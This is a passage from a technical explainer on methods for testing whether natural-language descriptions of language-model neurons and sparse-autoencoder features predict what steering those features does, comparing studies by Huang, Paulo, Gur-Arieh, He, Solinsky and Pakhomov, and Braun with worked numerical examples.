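FADE sets features to values that may never occur naturally. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues instead give a neuron a value it has on another input. This tests whether the neuron carries the concept when the model is working normally.

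The test needs a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right. For a neuron with the description "years", the task could be to complete "The year after 2023 is". The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on a source input, such as the same sentence with "college" in place of "2023", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the base input, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
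3. Check whether the model now behaves as it did on the source input, where it could not give a correct next year.

Formally, the description passes if

$$\tau(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

for all pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Here $z$ is the neuron's activation on $s$, $M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)$ is the model's run on $b$ with the neuron set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the relevant behaviour, such as whether the answer is the correct next year. If the model still answers "2024" after the swap, the neuron does not control whether it treats the word as a year.

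Huang and colleagues applied their framework to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that matched its description, and 50% of the sentences on which it fired matched the description. In the intervention test, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts.

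A neuron could fail this test and still contribute to a concept. If 20 neurons all signal that a word is a year, swapping one leaves the other 19 in place, and the answer may not change. Huang and colleagues think the important structure is probably spread over many neurons. The result therefore shows only that these neurons don't control the concept individually. The low faithfulness of neurons in FADE is consistent with this, although that test may also have changed the neurons too little.

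Swapping activations can show that the model relies on a feature in normal operation, while steering can show that the feature is useful for changing the output, even if the model rarely uses it that way.

### Comparing interventions of equal strength

A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look easy to describe. If it forces the model to write "the" after every prompt, the description "the word 'the'" fits perfectly. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed intervention strength, which they define as

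$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $p$ and $p_I$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with the intervention. The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For example, if two words each have a probability of 0.5 and the intervention changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

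For each feature, the researchers searched for the amount of steering that came within 10% of a target divergence. They used 30 prompts that ended at the first token on which the feature fired, and generated up to eight more tokens with and without steering. A scoring model, Llama-3.1 8B, then estimated how likely the description was to follow each text. The intervention score is the average difference:

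$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_{i}[\log p(z\mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g}[\log p(z\mid g)]\right]$$

Here $z$ is the description, $i$ is a text with steering and $g$ is a text without it. If the description is ten times as likely after the steered texts as after the unsteered ones, the score is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The score rises with any shift towards the description, while FADE counts how many individual texts contain the concept.

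Unlike in FADE, the explainer in this experiment wrote its descriptions after seeing which next words the intervention made more likely on ten prompts, which were separate from the 30 used for scoring. Good scores therefore show that the effects of steering can be described, but they don't show whether a description of what activates the feature also predicts those effects.

Paulo and colleagues compared SAE features of Gemma 2 9B with two controls, an SAE with random directions and real features with shuffled descriptions. The real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both, especially under stronger interventions. Shuffling the descriptions is a particularly useful control because steering still disturbs the text by the same amount, so the scores would not have changed if they had measured only that disturbance.

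At layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. This suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. It doesn't mean that better descriptions of the input predict the output worse, because the two scores used different descriptions.

### Matching a description to steered text

A more recent test replaces the probability estimate with a multiple-choice question. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took it from a 2025 paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The researcher amplifies the feature while the subject model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then does the same with two random features. A judge, GPT-5.4 mini in *SAEExplainer*, sees the description and the three sets of text in random order, and picks the set that fits the description best. A judge choosing at random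 would be right one time in three.

As in intervention scoring, the researchers adjust the steering strength to reach chosen KL divergences. The random features also serve as a control. Because every set of text comes from a steered model, damaged writing alone doesn't identify the right set.

SAEExplainer is a language model that writes a description directly from a feature's output direction. He et al. first trained it on Neuronpedia's descriptions, then rewarded it for descriptions that let another language model write texts that strongly activated the feature. They tested it on 300 new features per layer. The table shows the percentage of the time the judge picked the right set for SAEExplainer's descriptions and for two kinds from Neuronpedia.

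| Subject model and layer | Neuronpedia's default | Written by GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 38.3 |

A third of the answers would be right by chance, which partly explains why these percentages look much better than FADE's scores. If the judge either recognised the right set or guessed, 71% correct would mean it recognised the set for about 56% of features. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, every method scores close to chance. The descriptions also did poorly there on a test of what activates the features, so it's unclear whether the descriptions are wrong or the features have no recognisable effect.

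The multiple-choice test is also easier to pass, because the description only has to fit the right set better than two sets from unrelated features. "Legal language" could be chosen even if the steered text contains only a few formal phrases. In FADE, a feature that raised the share of continuations containing its concept from zero to 4% would score only 0.04. A pass therefore shows that the description is at least partly correct about the feature's effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large, as a high faithfulness score would.

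Rewarding descriptions for activating the feature improved scores less on the steering test than on an input-side test. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of this training raised the input-side score by 20 percentage points but the steering score by only 5. When He and colleagues let the training choose from more candidate descriptions per feature, the descriptions led to more texts that activated the feature, but the judge matched the descriptions to steered text less often.

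The two fixed-strength tests gave different results for late layers. Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores in later layers of Gemma 2 9B, which they attribute to those layers being closer to the output. In the same model, He and colleagues found that the judge did worst at the deepest layer they tested, 90% of the way through the model, even though the descriptions still predicted well what activated the features. The tests used different SAEs, scoring methods and descriptions. Paulo and colleagues' descriptions came from the words that steering promoted, while SAEExplainer learned mainly from what activates a feature. Features in late layers may therefore have clear effects that descriptions of what activates them don't capture.

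## Features whose effect does not match their description

A feature can respond to one concept and make the model write about another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Both behaviors fit a feature that promotes the concept of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An explainer that receives only the activating sentences would probably call it "business competition", and anyone who steered with it on that basis would get an unexpected result.

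In a model that predicts the next word, it is normal for a feature to fire on one thing and make another more likely. A feature that fires on "San" and makes "Francisco" more likely is useful because its input and output differ. An SAE also has separate weights for reading and writing, and its training objective doesn't require one short description to fit both.

FADE does not work well for features like this. The description "business competition" could score well on clarity, responsiveness and purity, but close to zero on faithfulness. The description "war" matches the feature's effect on the output, but texts about war may not activate the feature, so the description's clarity could fall below 0.5. Puri and colleagues would then not run the steering test, which the description might have passed.

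### Reading a description off the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe a feature by what it promotes. The first, VocabProj, treats the feature's output direction $v_f$ as if it were the model's final vector and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, as the model does before its last step, and $W_U$ holds one row of weights per token. An explainer, GPT-4o mini, writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, so the method needs no input text.

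The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random excerpts from the Pile, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score over all positions and gives the explainer the 20 tokens with the largest average increases and the 20 with the largest average decreases.

VocabProj skips every layer after the feature, while TokenChange includes them. Skipping them matters most for features in early layers, where many layers follow, and VocabProj's descriptions are worse at predicting the effects of steering there. Both methods take little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the neurons of Gemma-2-2b, collecting activating examples from 25,000 short excerpts takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

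### Testing descriptions on both sides

For their input-based test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. This test is more lenient than FADE's clarity. If one of the first five sentences activates an SAE feature and the other nine leave it at zero, the description passes, but the Gini coefficient would be only 0.2 (with ties counted as half).

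The rate of passing by chance also differs between kinds of features. A neuron has some value on every text, so an unrelated description passes about half the time. If an SAE feature fires on one text in a hundred, an unrelated description passes about 5% of the time, because the feature usually stays at zero on all ten sentences.

The output-based test is multiple-choice: a judge sees three sets of steered texts and picks the set that fits the description. Each set contains 12 short texts, generated from three prompts at four steering strengths, two positive and two negative. He and colleagues later used the same test for SAEExplainer.

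In the main experiments, on Gemma-2-2b and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions from activating examples did better on the input-based test, and those from VocabProj and TokenChange usually did better on the output-based test. For Gemma-2-2b, combining the methods beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. For example, on SAE features of the vector passed between layers, the pass rate on the input-based test rose from about 57% with activating examples alone to 67% when the explainer also received the tokens from VocabProj or TokenChange.

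Further results are less clear. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with 95% margins of error of about one to three percentage points. "Layer vectors" refers to SAEs trained on the vectors passed between layers, and "neuron blocks" to SAEs trained on the output of blocks of neurons.

| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B, neuron blocks: input | Output | GPT-2 small, layer vectors: input | Output | GPT-2 small, neuron blocks: input | Output |
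|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, explainer gets the raw data | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, finished descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Activating examples did as well as the output-based methods on the output test for the layer vectors of GPT-2 small. For its neuron blocks, every method scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the GPT-2 results noisy and suggest that the model's small size may be the reason.

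Giving the explainer all the raw data consistently improved the input score. Joining the finished descriptions gave the best output score for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the input score from 56.4% to 39.1%. The input score probably fell because the language model also writes sentences about the output half of the joined description, which don't activate the feature. The best way to combine the information therefore depends on what the description is for.

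Puri and colleagues found a similar trade-off with FADE. They described each feature of the smaller Gemma Scope SAE by the ten words its direction promotes most, the method that gave "troubles, difficulties, problems" for feature 1139. On average, these lists scored higher on faithfulness than descriptions based on activating examples (0.29 compared with 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57).

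The format may explain part of the gain in faithfulness, because steering tends to make the model repeat the promoted words, and the evaluating LLM can easily match the resulting text to a list of those words. Even with this gain, 0.29 is far from 1, so wrong descriptions explain only part of the low faithfulness of SAE features, unless the word lists are also poor descriptions of what the features do.

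### How often the two descriptions agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions from activating examples and from VocabProj by hand for 100 SAE features of Gemma-2-2b. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

- In 41%, the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with business competition and war.
- In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description.
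- In 13%, there was no clear relation between them.

One feature in the second group fires on references to political events and milestones and promotes words for days, weeks and months. A feature in the last group fires on notable places and organisations, but its VocabProj description is about self-reflection and purpose.

The analysis covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the shares may differ among all features. Some of the unrelated pairs could also have passed by chance.

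Output descriptions can also help when there are no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features that Neuronpedia lists as "dead" because no text in its sample activated them. They wrote up to 1,600 prompts per feature from the VocabProj and TokenChange results. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the layer vectors and 9.1% of those in the neuron blocks. One feature promotes words about games and players, and a line about player choices and branching narratives activated it. However, most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Without a comparison using random tokens, it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed.

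### Features that suppress a concept

A feature may make the model write less about a concept. FADE's faithfulness score can't measure this directly, because it sets any decrease from the baseline to zero. A better formula alone would not fix the problem, because a decrease is hard to detect when the concept is already rare. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations, a set of 50 contains one example on average and has none 36% of the time by chance.

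Suppression is easier to detect with opening texts that usually lead to the concept. If 30 of 50 continuations contain the concept with the feature switched off and only 10 do with the feature raised, the suppression is clear.

FADE's negative factors can help when raising a feature suppresses the concept, because setting the feature to a negative value may then promote the concept and produce a positive score. But SAE features never take negative values in normal use, so the model was not trained to handle them. The score also doesn't record the sign of the best factor, so a feature that promotes a concept can get the same score as one that suppresses it.

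The output-based test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Their explainer receives both the most promoted and the most suppressed tokens, and the judge receives texts from positive and negative steering together, so a description can pass by naming a concept that the feature suppresses. The problem is in the test, which misses the decrease, and in the description, which omits the direction of the effect, rather than in the feature. The direction matters because someone who wants less of a concept needs to know whether to raise or lower the feature.

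### Features that act together

A feature's effect can depend on how many other features signal the same concept. Suppose the model is about to write "is" or "are". Its score for "are" minus its score for "is" starts at −3, and each of three plural features adds 2.

| Plural features left on | Score difference | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
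| 0 | −3 | 5% |

Suppose three features are each correctly described as "plural", and the model always writes the likelier word. Switching off any one feature leaves the text unchanged, but switching off two changes the verb. Each feature contributes to the choice of verb, but a test that changes one feature and reads only the generated text misses that contribution.

FADE could also make the opposite error and attribute to one feature an effect that normally requires several features. A feature that adds 2 can't outweigh the −3 by itself, but at 50 times its usual strength it would add 100.

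Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After a prompt such as "the men in the park", the model should continue with "are", "do" or "have". They trained SAEs on parts of the model and traced how features active on a plural subject lead to a plural verb. They measured how likely the model was to produce a singular or a plural verb, rather than rating finished texts. This measure can reveal an effect too small to change the chosen word.

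Researchers identified features for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". The first two names describe what the features respond to, and the third describes what the feature causes. Removing these features from the vectors of a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to those of a singular subject made it produce plural verbs.

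The corresponding singular features were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B. If the model writes singular verbs when no plural feature is present, adding a singular feature changes little. A "singular noun" feature can therefore have a correct description but little influence on the verb, in which case the causality assumption doesn't hold.

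They also found that only some of the features Pythia-70M activates on plural nouns affect the verb when altered. The description "plural noun" fits all of these features, so it doesn't show which ones change the verb. The others may still affect something else, such as the choice between "it" and "they". Grammatical number is an unusually easy case because the relevant outputs are a few known verb forms. A concept like "references to trouble" has no such short list of outputs.

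### Later layers that compensate

Even if a feature changes the model's vector as expected, later layers can undo the change. If steering adds 10 units of the "war" direction and a later layer subtracts 0.8 for each unit added, only 2 units reach the output. VocabProj would still give "war" as the description, because it does not account for the later layer.

Compensation can also hide the effect of switching a feature off. If a later layer restores the missing information from other features or earlier words, the output barely changes, even though the feature normally contributes to it.

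Whether the description or the steering test is at fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the goal is to control the output, the test correctly shows that the feature doesn't work as a control, and a description from VocabProj is misleading. But the test can underestimate what the feature normally contributes, so the description may be correct for a researcher who wants to know that contribution.

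Neither FADE nor the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure how often this happens. An easy check would be to compare the tokens from VocabProj with those from TokenChange. If the first list is about war and the second isn't, later layers have probably cancelled or transformed the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that the two methods often lead to similar descriptions, which suggests that later layers don't usually cancel the effect completely.

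### Changes that break the text

Very strong steering can stop a model from writing coherently, partly because each layer rescales the activation vector before using it. Suppose this vector has a length of 100 and steering adds a vector of length 500 at right angles to it. The new length is about 510, so after rescaling, the original contents are about a fifth of their former size. Later layers then have much less information about the preceding text.

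Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered a feature that they describe as "purchasing activities". They usually chose steering strengths to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 from the unsteered model's predictions. When they raised the target to 1, the model wrote long runs of "purchase", "buy" and the Spanish "comprar". Strong negative steering produced strings of zeros and ones.

When the output-based test was repeated on 800 features with targets of 0.5 and 1, the scores stayed similar even though more of the text was broken. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that the text makes sense, and neither does a good faithfulness score from FADE.

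The test is at fault. The repetition shows that the feature promotes the word, but not that steering can make the model write sensibly about purchases. Puri and colleagues think small changes to the evaluating LLM's prompt could solve the problem. For example, the prompt could also ask for a coherence rating, and the score could then ignore incoherent continuations.

### Steering that moves some inputs the wrong way

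An average effect can also hide opposite effects on individual inputs. Braun studied this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers compute from examples of a behaviour instead of taking them from an SAE. Each of the 36 behaviours had its own multiple-choice questions. For example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as the behaviour "myopic reward".

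For each behaviour, Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on 250 questions, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the vectors at layer 13. The steering vector is the average difference between them:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here $a(x_i, y_i^+)$ is the model's vector for question $x_i$ with the answer that shows the behaviour, and $a(x_i, y_i^-)$ is the vector with the other answer. Braun then added $s$ to the layer's output on 500 new questions and measured the change in the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour relative to the other answer.

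Steering increased most behaviours on average, but it moved the scores in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A shift in the wrong direction may be too small to change the answer.

Braun's two predictors of reliable steering, similar directions among the training examples and clear separation along $s$, can both be measured. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so $s$ is short compared with them. On average, the differences were about twice as long as $s$ for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine similarity with $s$ is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

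Braun's main measure of separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along $s$. Suppose the means are 1 and −1 and both groups follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4, and a threshold at zero misclassifies about 2% of examples. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1, and it misclassifies about 31%. Adding $s$ always moves the average of one group to the average of the other, but when the groups overlap this much, position along $s$ is a poor guide to the behaviour.

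Braun tried seven ways of writing the training examples, some with instructions or worked examples, but steering still moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others, which suggests that the behaviour matters more than the prompt. However, two vectors for the same behaviour often worked on different questions, so individual failures also depend on the vector.

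These results are correlations from one model's multiple-choice answers. SAE features might behave differently, since nobody computes their directions from examples of a behaviour. But FADE's faithfulness score could hide the same problem. Suppose a concept appears in 40% of continuations at baseline. If steering adds it to 30 of every 100 continuations and removes it from 10, its share rises to 60% and the score is 0.33. The score would be the same if steering added it to 20 and removed it from none. Because FADE continues the same opening texts with every factor, Puri and colleagues could report gains and losses separately without generating new text.

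### Whether a description needs to cover the output

One reply to these problems is that a description of what activates a feature is not a claim about what the feature causes. "Business competition" is accurate for the feature that promotes war, because the feature fires on sentences about that topic. Someone who uses the feature to find such sentences doesn't need to know how it affects the next word. On this view, low faithfulness shows that the causality assumption fails for the feature, but it isn't evidence against the description.

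Gur-Arieh and colleagues disagree, arguing that the concept a feature represents depends on its causal role in the model, which includes what activates it and what it changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov similarly hold that features get their meaning from the causal chains between prompt and output. If so, "business competition" is only half of a description. The dispute is partly about what "represents" means, and the reply still holds for a description that explicitly covers only the input.

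Public catalogues such as Neuronpedia usually list one short phrase per feature, and people use these phrases to choose features for steering. For the neuron blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions written from activating examples passed the output-based test 49.6% of the time. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for only about a quarter of the features. A phrase that correctly describes what activates a feature is therefore weak evidence about what steering with that feature will do.

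Catalogues could avoid the confusion by listing two descriptions for each feature, such as "fires on business competition" and "promotes war". Clarity, responsiveness and purity would apply to the first description, and faithfulness would apply to the second, with no minimum clarity required. Anyone steering a model could then choose features by the second description and check how many outputs improve and how many get worse on the kind of text they plan to steer.
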